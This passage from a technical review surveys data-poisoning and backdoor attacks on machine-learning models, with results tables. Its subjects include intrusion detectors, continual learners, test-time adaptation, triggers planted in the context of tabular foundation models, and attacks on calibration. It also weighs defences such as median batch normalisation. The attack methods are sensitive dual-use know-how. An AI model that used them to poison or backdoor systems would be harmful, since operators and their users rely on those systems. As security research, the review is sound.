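| Centroid | 545 | 683 | 839 | 578 |
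| k-means | 13 | 161 | 180 | 13 |
| Hidden Markov model | 6 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The k-means detector probably failed so much sooner than the centroid detector because each cluster averages over only some of the data, so one injected point moves its centre further. The k-means results also show that an inefficient search for attack points can make a detector look many times more secure than it is. A tester who used only a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate points by combining and mutating them, would have estimated the effort at 161 points when 13 were enough. A variant designed to save computing time needed 360 points and about 32 hours, compared with about eight and a half hours for the ordinary genetic algorithm and half a second for the quick rule.

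The team also tested the centroid detector in four configurations. It resisted the attack longest when it kept all its data and used a fixed threshold. It was easier to move when new points replaced old ones, as the theory predicts, or when the operator set the threshold so that a certain percentage of the training data counted as normal. With that kind of threshold, injected points can widen the accepted region as well as move it.

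### Tests on working intrusion detectors

The next experiments used open-source software for detecting attacks on web servers. SuStorID relies on hidden Markov models. The team managed to shift it by hand, but it crashed too often during training for automated tests. HMMPayl, which combines several hidden Markov models and inspects the bytes in each network packet, was more reliable.

The HMMPayl detector was trained on DARPA '99, a dataset of network traffic that US researchers made in 1999 to evaluate intrusion detectors. The attacker wanted to hide a seven-packet attack that overflowed a Microsoft web server's memory. To build each injected packet, the attacker chose byte values that were common in the attack but rare in the training data. If the detector flagged the packet, the attacker replaced its bytes one by one with the most common normal byte until it passed. On average, injecting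 packets equal to 0.486% of the training set was enough for all seven attack packets to pass. To hide only one attack packet, 15 or fewer injected packets were enough for a training set of 15,000, or 0.1%.

These low figures owe something to the attack data. BAE Systems noticed that many of the attack packets consisted mostly of the same two bytes repeated, and ran the test again with a newer and more varied collection. The training set was much smaller this time, at 500 points:

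| Injected points needed per attack packet | Number | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 1 | 0.2% |
| Median | 21 | 4.2% |
| Mean | 36.5 | 7.3% |
| Most | 254 | 50.8% |

Some attacks were still very easy to hide, but others required the attacker to inject half as many points as the detector started with. A detector's resistance depends so much on which attack has to go undetected that a single percentage cannot describe it.

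BAE Systems acknowledged that the DARPA '99 dataset was outdated but argued that this mattered little, since the tests measured resistance to drift, not overall accuracy. This is only partly convincing, because the injected packets work by making an attack's rare bytes more common in the training data, and the number needed depends on how rare those bytes were in the 1999 traffic. Shifting a detector trained on another network's traffic could take many more packets, or fewer. The experiments are better evidence that such an attack can work than of how much data it would take today.

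McPAD, which combines several one-class support vector machines, resisted every method the team tried. Injected points often raised the attack's score, but the threshold rose just as fast or faster, so the detector still flagged it. Even a single support vector machine from McPAD was hard to shift, although the same type of model had been easy to shift in the colour experiment, where the data were Gaussian and had three dimensions instead of McPAD's default of 160.

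BAE Systems concluded that McPAD's methods appeared relatively secure. But the attack rule had been designed for the colour data and did not suit network traffic, and the general-purpose searches were very slow. On HMMPayl, a genetic algorithm took about 26 hours to find five points for a training set of only 200 packets. The experiments therefore do not show whether McPAD withstood the attacks because it was robust or because the searches were poor.

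BAE Systems recommended that operators retrain at irregular intervals and choose training examples at random from a larger pool, but it did not test either measure. If the operator keeps one example in ten, the attacker has to send ten times as many to keep the same expected share of the training set. Random selection is therefore most useful against attackers who cannot easily send more.

### Accumulative poisoning

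Thutmose moved its detectors gradually towards a chosen anomaly. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a less gradual attack that lowers overall accuracy. The attacker first poisons a series of batches that leave accuracy almost unchanged but make the model unusually sensitive. A later trigger batch then causes most of the accuracy loss in a single update.

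This works because the effect of an update depends on where the model already is. Let L be the model's loss on ordinary inputs and ∇L its gradient, the direction in the space of parameters in which this loss rises fastest. Let g be the gradient that the model computes on the newly arrived batch, and η the learning rate. The update moves the parameters by −ηg, which changes the loss on ordinary inputs by approximately

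−η(∇L · g).

The attacker wants ∇L · g to be as negative as possible, so that the update raises the loss. In a well-trained model, ∇L is usually close to zero, and even a badly poisoned batch does limited harm in one step. The preparatory batches steer the model towards parameters at which L is still low but a poisoned batch can make the product strongly negative. If η is 0.01, for example, a product of −2 raises the loss by only 0.02, but a product of −200 raises it by about 2. (These numbers are illustrative.)

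Pang and colleagues simulated online and federated learning on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). After the preparatory phase, a single update on the trigger batch greatly reduced accuracy. Ordinary poisoning, without this preparation, did much less damage in one update.

An operator who watches only accuracy would have little reason to worry until the trigger batch arrives. Undoing the last update would restore accuracy but leave the model prepared, so another trigger batch could damage it again. To undo the preparation as well, the operator would have to restore a copy of the model saved before it began.

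The attacker has to craft batches for the model's current state and place them in the right order. This would be difficult for someone who submits examples to a company that shuffles its data and retrains once a week, so the experiments are more relevant to systems that update on each batch as it arrives.

### Making a continual learner forget

Continual learners, which train on one task after another, tend to lose earlier skills as they learn new ones. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) examines how attackers can use this tendency to make a model forget a chosen task, even when that task's own training data were clean.

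One defence against ordinary forgetting is to penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. The learner minimises

loss on the new task + λ Σ Iᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ* its value after the previous task, Iᵢ its estimated importance for earlier tasks, and λ the strength of the penalty. A larger λ preserves more old knowledge but makes new tasks harder to learn. Another defence, generative replay, trains a second model to produce imitations of old data, and the learner mixes these with the new examples.

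The simplest attack is to flip labels. The attacker takes examples from an old task, gives them wrong labels and adds them to the data for a later task. The model then learns to mislabel examples it used to get right. However, the attacker must control the labels, and old examples may look out of place in the new data.

PACOL, short for "Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learners", tries to produce the same effect without either problem. Label flipping does its damage through the gradient that the mislabelled examples produce, since the gradient determines how the parameters change. PACOL takes examples from the new task, keeps their correct labels, and alters their features slightly until they produce nearly the same gradient:

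gradient from (altered new example, correct label) ≈ gradient from (old example, wrong label).

The attacker alters examples for a series of model states, updating a copy of the model on the poisoned examples between rounds, so that the poison keeps working as training proceeds. A limit on how much any feature can change keeps the altered examples close to the originals.

In each experiment, the model learned five tasks in turn, and the attacker poisoned the data for the last two to reduce accuracy on the first. A white-box attacker knew the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker knew neither its parameters nor its design and developed the attack on a substitute model. The table gives accuracy on the first task after training on all five, when poison made up 5% of the data for the last two. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI) are penalty methods.

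| Learner and images | No attack | PACOL, black-box | PACOL, white-box | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotated handwritten digits | 63.2% | 59.6% | 55.7% | 33.0% |
| SI, rotated handwritten digits | 54.5% | 47.0% | 42.4% | 21.4% |
| Replay, rotated handwritten digits | 93.3% | 87.0% | 83.4% | 16.5% |
| Replay, pairs of handwritten digits | 87.1% | 63.7% | 65.7% | 4.3% |
| Replay, pairs of house-number digits | 71.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 14.7% |

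The first column of results is the baseline, showing how much the model forgets without an attack. Compared with this baseline, label flipping caused severe damage in every case, while PACOL caused moderate damage that varied with the learner and the images. Accuracy on the later tasks often stayed about the same, so an operator who tested only the newest task could miss the attack.

Some of the effects were too small to matter. When the black-box attacker poisoned 1% of the data, EWC correctly classified 62.6% of the rotated digits, against 63.2% without an attack, a difference well within the margin of error. On CIFAR-10 photographs, replay scored 78.3% without an attack and 75% to 76% when PACOL poisoned 3% of the data.

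PACOL has a weaker effect, but its examples are harder to filter out. Liu and Ditzler tested filters that detect unusual examples on a two-digit subset of the rotated digits. At the largest budget they tried, 5%, one distance-based filter caught 98.5% of the examples with flipped labels but only 7.8% of PACOL's. An isolation forest caught 76.7% and 6.6%, respectively. The share of PACOL's examples that the isolation forest caught rose almost in proportion to the budget, much as it would have if the filter had discarded examples at random. On the photographs, even flipped labels were hard to filter out. The distance-based filter caught 10.3% of them using raw pixels and 57.6% using features extracted by a neural network.

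The black-box attack sometimes did as much damage as the white-box one, which weakens the objection that poisoning works only if the attacker knows everything about the model. But even the black-box attacker had a sample of data from the old task, and could add altered examples to two whole tasks. The learner in the penalty experiments was also small, with two hidden layers of 400 units. Large models train on far more varied data, and these experiments don't show whether that would dilute the poison or give the attacker more old knowledge to erase.

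### Poisoned streams of device traffic

The Thutmose detectors and Liu and Ditzler's learners trained on stored datasets. *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tested models that update as traffic from connected household and industrial devices streams in. AutoML is software that automates steps such as preparing the data and selecting features. The traffic came from IoTID20, a public dataset for intrusion detection.

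The experiments covered five online learners based on decision trees. A Hoeffding tree adds a branch once there are enough examples to show with high confidence that the split is useful, and an adaptive version replaces branches that become inaccurate. The other three methods (adaptive random forests, streaming random patches and leveraging bagging) each combine many trees.

One attack replaced the labels of randomly chosen training examples with wrong ones. The other kept the labels but changed each feature of the chosen examples by a random amount of up to 10% of its range. The share of poisoned training examples ranged from 0% to 100%. The table shows overall accuracy. The unpoisoned figures come from the label-flipping runs.

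| Learner | No poison | 40% of labels flipped | All labels flipped | 40% noisy | All noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Adaptive random forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 5.8% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Leveraging bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 94.2% |
| Streaming random patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 5.5% | 89.2% | 93.4% |

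Flipping 40% of the labels seemed not to affect the two single trees, probably because they had learned to give the same answer to everything, which left little for a moderate attack to damage. If 94.2% of the test examples belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class is right 94.2% of the time, and its average precision, weighted by class size, is about 0.942², or 0.89. The trees' reported precision was 0.888 both before and after the attack. With all labels flipped, their accuracy was 5.8%, which is what a model would score by always predicting the other class.

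Leveraging bagging and streaming random patches both dropped below 30% when 40% of labels were flipped at random. Most labels are still correct at that rate, so a learner that followed the majority would continue to do well. Something in how the two ensembles learn or adapt must have amplified the effect of the poison, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

Random noise did much less harm than flipped labels. This fits the theoretical result that changes averaging to zero are easier to overcome than changes that push consistently in one direction, although that proof covers a different type of model. The only large loss was for leveraging bagging, whose score fell from 89.4% in the noise experiment's unpoisoned run to 60.7% at 40% noise, then rose to 94.2% when every example was noisy. Because the score recovered under the heavier attack, the drop may be due to the particular run.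 Nwokoye and colleagues leave repeated runs and significance tests to future work.

They also tested a form of adversarial training, in which the learner receives an extra sample, made with the same method as the attack, for every batch. Against noise, it raised leveraging bagging from 60.7% to 90.4% at the 40% rate. The version for flipped labels reduced streaming random patches from 93.6% to 11.2% when there was no attack, but the same defended learner scored 90.6% when the attacker flipped every label.

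A plausible explanation for this odd pattern is that, with two classes, flipping an already flipped label makes it correct again. The defence therefore adds wrong labels to clean data and correct labels to fully poisoned data. Its success on fully poisoned data is little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who flips a few per cent of the labels.

Nwokoye and colleagues also tracked the accuracy of leveraging bagging over time at 40% noise. They used rolling accuracy, which covers only recent examples, and prequential accuracy, for which the model classifies each example before learning from it. Unlike a single figure for the whole run, these measures can show when a decline begins. However, the researchers did not stop the injection and wait, so their results do not show whether the loss would persist on clean traffic.

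The study's attack rates also limit what it can show about outsiders. It calls a 40% attack rate mild, but an outsider would seldom control that much of a large company's labelled data. Liu and Ditzler poisoned at most 5% of the data in a task, and some Thutmose attacks needed less than 1%. Those attacks used carefully chosen examples, while the attacks on device traffic were random, so a careful attacker might also need a much smaller share of the device traffic.

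### When retraining weakens an attack

A model that forgets old tasks as it learns new ones can also forget the effects of injected data. If a company retrains from scratch each week on the latest ten weeks of data, an example injected today will drop out of the training set after ten weeks. The effect may last longer if the company uses the current model to select which examples to keep, since a detector that has already shifted will accept data that the original would have rejected.

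*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) provides some evidence on retraining through its study of backdoor attacks on tabular data, such as census or credit records. The attack converts categories such as occupation into numbers, which lets the attacker calculate a single trigger, a small change to all the features of a record. In the tests described here, the attacker poisoned 2% of the training data.

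The researchers simulated natural drift by altering a random quarter of the columns. They replaced each category with the rarest one in its column, and shifted and stretched numerical values. They applied this change to all the test data and to a quarter of the training examples, then fully retrained the model. In a separate test without retraining, they replaced a quarter of the values in each test record at random. The table gives the share of triggered inputs for which the backdoor worked.

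| Model | Data | Random changes, no retraining | Drift and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | Census income | 90.8% | 19.4% |
| TabNet | Forest cover | 98.7% | 24.3% |
| SAINT | Census income | 96.3% | 99.4% |
| SAINT | Forest cover | 91.6% | 91.5% |

The backdoor mostly stopped working in TabNet but survived almost intact in SAINT, although both are neural networks designed for tables. Their ordinary accuracy after drift and retraining was similar, so it did not reveal this difference. TabNet scored 85.2% and SAINT 84.1% on the census data, and both scored about 92% on the forest data.

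Tajalli and colleagues suggest that scheduled retraining could remove implanted triggers over time. Given the SAINT results, operators cannot rely on it without testing for the trigger. Even the TabNet results do not prove that retraining was responsible, because the data changed as well. The drift may have obscured the trigger or made the poisoned examples less consistent with one another. The test without retraining is not a proper control either, since it changed different values in each record. To separate the causes, researchers would have to retrain one copy of the model on data without drift and test another copy on the drifted inputs without retraining it.

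## Experiments on data injected during inference

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is answering requests, so the operator has no chance to inspect new data before the model learns from them, as they would with retraining. Most research on this method concerns image classifiers, which often fail when fog, blur or poor lighting makes new images look different from the training images.

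### Adapting to new inputs without labels

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next, on a common scale. Each of these layers subtracts a mean μ from an activation z, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies two learned parameters, γ and β:

z′ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β.

An ordinary deployed model uses values of μ and σ stored during training. If fog lowers the activations throughout, these values no longer fit, and later layers receive numbers on the wrong scale. The simplest form of test-time adaptation recomputes μ and σ from each incoming batch, which restores the usual scale.

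A method called TENT also updates γ and β. It has no labels to show which answers are wrong, so it tries to make the model more certain of its answers. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to class j. With two classes, probabilities of 50% and 50% give an entropy of 0.69, while 99% and 1% give 0.06. After each batch, TENT moves γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the average entropy. This helps if the model's leading guess is usually right, but it reinforces wrong guesses as well.

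Test-time adaptation can improve accuracy substantially. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a classifier with 93.0% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs but only 19.2% on photographs with very low contrast. After TENT had adapted the classifier to 40 batches of low-contrast images, its accuracy on such images rose to 84.3%.

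### How one user's inputs change another user's answer

A frozen classifier processes each image separately, so one user's images cannot affect how it classifies another's. When the mean μ and standard deviation σ are computed from the current batch, each image's activations depend on all the other images in that batch.

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study. Suppose a batch has 200 activations, of which 190 are clean and centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker supplies the other ten, each with a value of 20. The injected values add up to 200, so the mean moves from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation rises to about 4.5. With γ = 1 and β = 0, a clean activation of 2 would normally stay at 2 but now becomes (2 − 1)/4.5, or about 0.2. A feature that stood out in a clean image has almost vanished, although nobody altered that image. The median, or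 middle value, moves only from 0 to about 0.07.

The system discards a batch's mean and standard deviation after processing the batch, so an attack that works only through them affects only that batch. Changes to γ and β, or to running averages that the system keeps, carry over to later batches and can cause a persistent shift.

### The 2023 attacks

Cong and colleagues attacked four adaptation methods: TENT, RPL, DUA and TTT. RPL resembles TENT but is less sensitive to wrong guesses. DUA updates running averages of μ and σ with each new image. TTT rotates each incoming image and trains the model to recognise the rotation, since models that do this well also tend to classify well.

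The attacker knew which method the system used and had images similar to its training data, but did not know the model's design, see its outputs or control when the poisoned images arrived. To attack TENT and RPL, the attacker trained a substitute model and altered images until that model was as uncertain about them as possible. For TTT, the attacker altered images to make their rotation hard to recognise. For DUA, random noise was enough, and the attacker needed no substitute model.

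In one experiment, ten poisoned images reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.2% to 41.8%. The detailed results show that the method was DUA, although the paper's introduction attributes the drop to TTT. The model had received no clean images before or between the ten, which matters because DUA gives its earliest inputs the most weight. Under the study's settings, the first ten images make up more than half of DUA's running averages (calculated from its update formula, not reported in the paper). Ten images received after long use would make up only about 5%.

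Disrupting the other methods took more poisoned images. For TTT, 100 poisoned images lowered accuracy on blurred photographs by 36.9 points, to 27.0%. For TENT, 40 batches of 200 poisoned images lowered it by 12.5 points on foggy photographs and 15.2 on low-contrast ones. The same number lowered RPL's accuracy by 7.7 and 10.1 points, respectively.

These tests also used only poisoned images, but Cong and colleagues ran others that mixed clean and poisoned inputs in random order. When each input had a 20% chance of being poisoned, TENT lost 2.9 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs and 11.6 on low-contrast ones. The low-contrast loss was about three-quarters of the loss when every input was poisoned. TTT's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 93.4% without poison to 88.5% when half the inputs were poisoned and 86.6% when 80% were.

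### Clean data before and after the attack

Warming up a model on unpoisoned images before the attack gave it little protection. Adapting to 5,000 unpoisoned blurred images raised TTT's accuracy by 8.5 points, but 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6 points. With 200 poisoned images, the loss was 32.8 points after this warm-up and 37.7 points without it.

Clean images helped much more when they arrived after the attack. When DUA received 500 poisoned images followed by 500 clean ones, its accuracy on blurred photographs was 66.2%, compared with 44.4% in the opposite order. Recovery was nearly as good after 500 poisoned images as after 50, when accuracy reached 66.6%.

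This follows from DUA's formula. Late in a stream, each new image has a weight of about 0.5% in the running averages, so each clean image preserves about 99.5% of the earlier influence. After 500 clean images, 0.995^500, or about 8%, of the poison's influence remains. Influence decays in the same way in the centroid detector with finite memory.

The damage can still outlast the attack. An operator who switched off adaptation right after the last poisoned image would keep the damaged model, and a system with little traffic might take days to receive 500 clean images. Cong and colleagues note that the temporary loss could be enough to cause a safety incident, and leave the study of irreversible damage to future work.

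They also tested four defences on TTT. Reducing the number of colours, compressing the images, and randomly resizing and padding them did not stop the attack. Adversarial training stopped it, but lowered accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that the first studies assumed too much. In one of those studies, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the Distribution Invading Attack, in which the attacker knows the model's current parameters and the other users' images in the batch, and so can tailor the poison to those images. Su and colleagues also object that Cong and colleagues injected all their poison before ordinary adaptation began. This is true of the tests that used only poisoned images, but not of those with mixed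 streams.

Their own attacker knows the model's design and initial parameters, which is plausible when a service uses a publicly available model. The attacker cannot see later parameters or other people's images, and must inject poison while the system is serving other users. To keep up with the changing model, the attacker trains a copy to reproduce the probabilities the service returns for the attacker's own images.

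Su and colleagues found that images altered solely to maximise the model's error produced activations unlike those of clean images, so what the model learned from them hardly carried over to other users' images. They therefore required poisoned images to resemble clean ones in the network's intermediate layers. In an attack on TENT that pushed poisoned images towards confident wrong answers, adding this requirement raised the error rate on other users' clean images from 20.2% to 54.1%.

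The researchers compared this low-entropy attack with a high-entropy one, which makes the model uncertain while giving the correct class almost no probability. They also adapted the earlier attack on TENT to their conditions. The table shows error rates on other users' images from CIFAR10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with blur, noise, fog and other corruptions. Without adaptation, the classifier's error rate was 43.8%.

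| Adaptation method | No attack | Attack by Cong and colleagues, adapted | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 33.8% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 22.4% | 52.0% | 72.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 23.4% | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 17.8% | 34.0% | 18.7% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 16.6% | 18.1% | 17.5% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 18.8% | 19.1% | 17.0% |

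Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work suggested. The table supports this for CoTTA and ROID, which lost less than three points under any of these attacks. CoTTA predicts with a slowly updated average of past models and sometimes resets parameters to their original values, while ROID keeps mixing the original model back in. But TENT and RPL, which Cong and colleagues had also attacked, did worse under both new attacks than a classifier that never adapted. The two studies therefore differ less on TENT and RPL than on how far the results extend to other methods.

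An experiment with a basic entropy-minimising learner helps explain the differences. Ignoring uncertain inputs cut its error rate from 73.9% to 35.9% under the high-entropy attack, but only from 54.1% to 46.2% under the low-entropy attack, because the model is confident about those poisoned images. Training the model to give consistent answers to altered copies of each image cut both rates to 24% or less. Adding a slowly updated average reduced them to about 20%, close to TENT's error rate of 19.7% without an attack.

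Some conditions still favoured the attacker. By default, poisoned images made up half of all inputs, far more than most outsiders could supply to a busy service. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, compared with about 13% in the earlier study. The attacker also saw the model's output probabilities, which the earlier attacker did not. An attacker who sends 1% of the traffic would probably do much less damage, so the error rates in the table do not represent a typical service.

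Adaptation can also increase errors without an attacker. On CIFAR100-C, which has 100 classes, TENT's error rate was 60.3% with no attack, compared with 46.2% for the unadapted classifier. One type of poison reduced TENT's error rate to 33.9%. Without an unadapted copy of the classifier for comparison, an operator might blame an attacker for errors that TENT's updates caused.

### Replacing the mean with the median

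Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, propose a defence that changes only the batch-normalisation layers. They replace the batch mean with the median η, and compute the spread as the average squared distance from η:

ρ² = mean of (z − η)².

According to their theorem, a single extreme value can move the mean of a batch any distance, but the median must lie between the smallest and largest clean values as long as the attacker controls less than half of the batch.

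That range can still be wide. In the illustration above, ten injected values out of 200 moved the median by 0.07 standard deviations, but 80 would move it by almost one. The theorem also doesn't cover the spread, which MedBN still calculates as a mean. Ten injected values of 20 raise ρ to about 4.6, which reduces a clean activation of 2 to about 0.4. This is better than the 0.2 that ordinary batch normalisation gives, but far from 2.

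The experiments used two forms of the Distribution Invading Attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model give one clean image a label of the attacker's choice. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to raise the error rate on all clean images in the batch. The table shows results on CIFAR10-C for a model that recomputes the statistics of each batch and updates nothing else.

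| Malicious images per batch of 200 | Targeted success, mean | Targeted success, median | Error rate, mean | Error rate, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| 10 | 21.6% | 7.1% | 19.1% | 16.4% |
| 20 | 42.0% | 10.3% | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| 40 | 84.0% | 19.2% | 31.0% | 22.3% |
| 80 | 99.5% | 38.3% | 50.5% | 34.2% |

The median helped at every injection fraction, most clearly against targeted attacks. On ImageNet-C, a harder benchmark with 1,000 classes, it reduced the success of targeted attacks from 97.8% to 0.4% when 10% of each batch was malicious.

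Without an attack, the median defence raised the error rate by 0.3 points on CIFAR10-C, 0.7 on CIFAR100-C and 2.9 on ImageNet-C. Park and colleagues also tried a median-based measure of spread, which removes the weakness described above. On CIFAR10-C, this cut the success rate of targeted attacks further, from 19.2% to 2.9%. But on ImageNet-C, the error rate without an attack rose to 85.1%, higher than the 81.5% for ordinary batch normalisation under an indiscriminate attack. They therefore kept the mean-based measure of spread.

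Filtering out uncertain inputs gave less protection. The malicious images mostly had low entropy, so two methods with such filters failed to remove many of them. Malicious images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards. Running averages worked better. A version that gave 80% of the weight to earlier statistics reduced targeted success on CIFAR10-C to 18.2% without the median and to 8.7% with it.

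The attacker in these tests knew the model, the defence, every image in the batch and the labels. Su and colleagues consider these assumptions unrealistic. Park and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew only the initial parameters. Against TENT, this attacker succeeded in 53.7% of cases with the mean and 11.2% with the median, compared with 72.4% and 18.4% for the attacker who knew everything.

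They also tested an attack that tried to evade the defence by keeping the median of the malicious activations close to that of the clean ones. It succeeded in only 7.5% of cases against the median, less often than the ordinary attack. An attack designed to evade a defence should do at least as well as one that isn't, so this result is weak evidence of what a better-designed attack could achieve. An attack aimed at inflating the spread would be a harder test.

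Most of these attacks hit a single batch after a series of clean ones. When the attacker poisoned every batch, TENT's error rate on CIFAR10-C was 35.7%, compared with 28.1% for the single-batch attack. The method that only recomputes batch statistics keeps nothing from one batch to the next, but its error rate also rose, from 31.0% to 35.3%. Some difference between the two tests other than accumulated damage must therefore have contributed, and perhaps only half of TENT's increase came from lasting changes. With the median, TENT's error rate under the continuous attack was 25.8%.

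MedBN also cannot help when the poison acts through something other than batch statistics. Cong and colleagues tested TTT with group normalisation, which calculates its statistics within a single image, so other images in the batch cannot affect them. The attack still succeeded because TTT's updates changed the network that processed all later images.

### Newer attacks on adaptation

More recent work has looked for attacks that operators are less likely to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) argues that attacks are easy to notice when they lower accuracy overall or for a whole class. Its attack targets individual samples and pursues stealth only as far as this does not interfere with the targeting. The intended result resembles a backdoor, but the attacker needs no access to the training data.

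*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated systems that personalise a model for each client during use. It cites the 2023 studies as evidence that a few poisoned samples can substantially degrade adaptation. This is true of a newly started DUA model, but the results for CoTTA and ROID are evidence against it as a general rule.

### Models that use labelled examples as context

Some models can take on a new task during inference without changing their parameters. A tabular foundation model, for example, trains in advance on many tables. An operator then supplies labelled rows, called the context, together with the new rows to classify. The model infers the relation between features and labels from the context each time, so anyone who can influence the context can influence its answers.

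In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on two intrusion-detection datasets. CIC-IDS2017 contains ordinary network traffic and attacks, and N-BaIoT contains traffic from connected devices, some of it from botnets. Each context had 2,000 rows, half benign and half malicious, and the researchers repeated each test five times with different samples. The attacker's budget ranged from 0.5% to 20%.

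The simplest attack relabelled malicious rows as benign. At a budget of 10%, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL both still classified more than 99% of the CIC-IDS2017 test rows correctly. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 scored 98.9%, but TabICL fell to 88.2%, with large differences between runs. On N-BaIoT at 20%, TabPFN-2.5 scored 99.6% and TabICL scored 86.9%.

Adding a trigger made the attack far more efficient. The attacker set a few features of the chosen rows to an extreme value, ten standard deviations above the mean, and labelled the rows benign. The researchers then gave malicious test rows the same extreme values and counted how many the model accepted as benign:

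| Model and data | Ten triggered rows in a context of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5, CIC-IDS2017 | 95.9% accepted |
| TabICL, CIC-IDS2017 | 99.7% accepted |
| TabPFN-2.5, N-BaIoT | 100% accepted |
| TabICL, N-BaIoT | 99.7% accepted |

On CIC-IDS2017, every triggered row evaded detection when the attacker controlled at least 2% of the context. Accuracy on ordinary rows stayed above 99.8% even when the attacker controlled 20%, so a test on clean data would not reveal the attack. A check for implausible values probably would, because the trigger was deliberately extreme. The researchers also changed the features after standardising them and did not check whether real network traffic could produce the resulting values.

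The third attack used only genuine, correctly labelled rows. The attacker could influence which rows entered the context and chose those closest to the opposite class, to try to blur the boundary between the classes. The attack had no systematic effect. When such rows made up 20% of the context, TabPFN-2.5's accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 was 99.6%, against 99.8% with a random context. Accuracy on the hardest tenth of the test rows didn't steadily decline either. Nassiri and colleagues caution that other ways of choosing rows might work. Their datasets were also easy, with accuracy above 99% before any attack, so there were few borderline cases for a distorted context to change.

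The control was XGBoost, a conventional model built from decision trees, trained on clean copies of the same rows. It accepted none of the triggered rows. This suggests that the attacks on the other models worked through the context and that the trigger alone did not make rows look benign. It doesn't mean that XGBoost is safer, since it never received the poison.

An outsider would still need a way to get mislabelled rows into the context, but a fraudster can already do this if undisputed payments are labelled honest. If the operator picks 2,000 recent payments as context, an attack could need only ten poisoned rows among them, even if the full archive holds a million labelled payments.

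Since the model's parameters stay fixed, the damage should last only as long as the poisoned rows remain in the context, though Nassiri and colleagues did not test recovery. If an operator builds a new context for each request, the poison affects only the requests whose context includes it, but if the operator reuses one stored context, the ten rows can keep admitting triggered traffic for months. The operator would have to find the rows to remove them, but would not have to retrain the model.

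## Experiments on confidence

Attacks on a model's confidence can leave all its answers unchanged. Researchers have mostly studied these attacks by altering the inputs to a fixed model, and far less by poisoning the data a model learns from.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort N predictions into bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each bin B, they compare the share of predictions that were correct with the average confidence, then take a weighted average of the gaps:

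ECE = Σ (|B|/N) × |accuracy in B − average confidence in B|,

where |B| is the number of predictions in the bin. A reliability diagram shows the same comparison as a graph, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the model is overconfident, and points above it mean that it is underconfident.

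Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, gets 900 right and gives each one a confidence of 0.9. Its calibration error is 0. An attack then lowers every confidence to 0.6 without changing any answers. Accuracy is still 90%, but the calibration error rises to 0.30. If the operator refers every case with confidence below 0.7 to staff, the attack increases the number of referrals from 0 to 1,000.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. The model in this example had a calibration error of 0 before the attack, but it gave its 100 wrong answers the same confidence as its 900 right ones. The measure also treats underconfidence, which wastes staff time, the same as overconfidence, which lets mistakes through.

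### Four calibration attacks

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, altered images slightly to change a classifier's confidence while keeping its answer the same. They tested four forms of attack:

- An underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the probability of the predicted class and that of the runner-up.
- An overconfidence attack pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 100%.
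- A maximum miscalibration attack makes the model underconfident when it is right and overconfident when it is wrong, so the attacker must know the correct answers.
- A random confidence attack picks a target confidence for each image at random, which produces less extreme and more believable values.

The experiments attacked a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT). The images came from CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and a set of German traffic signs. In the black-box tests, the attacker repeatedly queried the model and used its output probabilities to improve the alteration to the image. The table shows the calibration error.

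| Model and images | No attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 5.2% | 54.0% | 12.4% | 60.6% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 3.5% | 36.1% | 2.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 1.9% | 39.6% | 2.9% | 41.9% | 39.9% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 6.4% | 57.2% | 4.3% | 61.6% | 54.9% |
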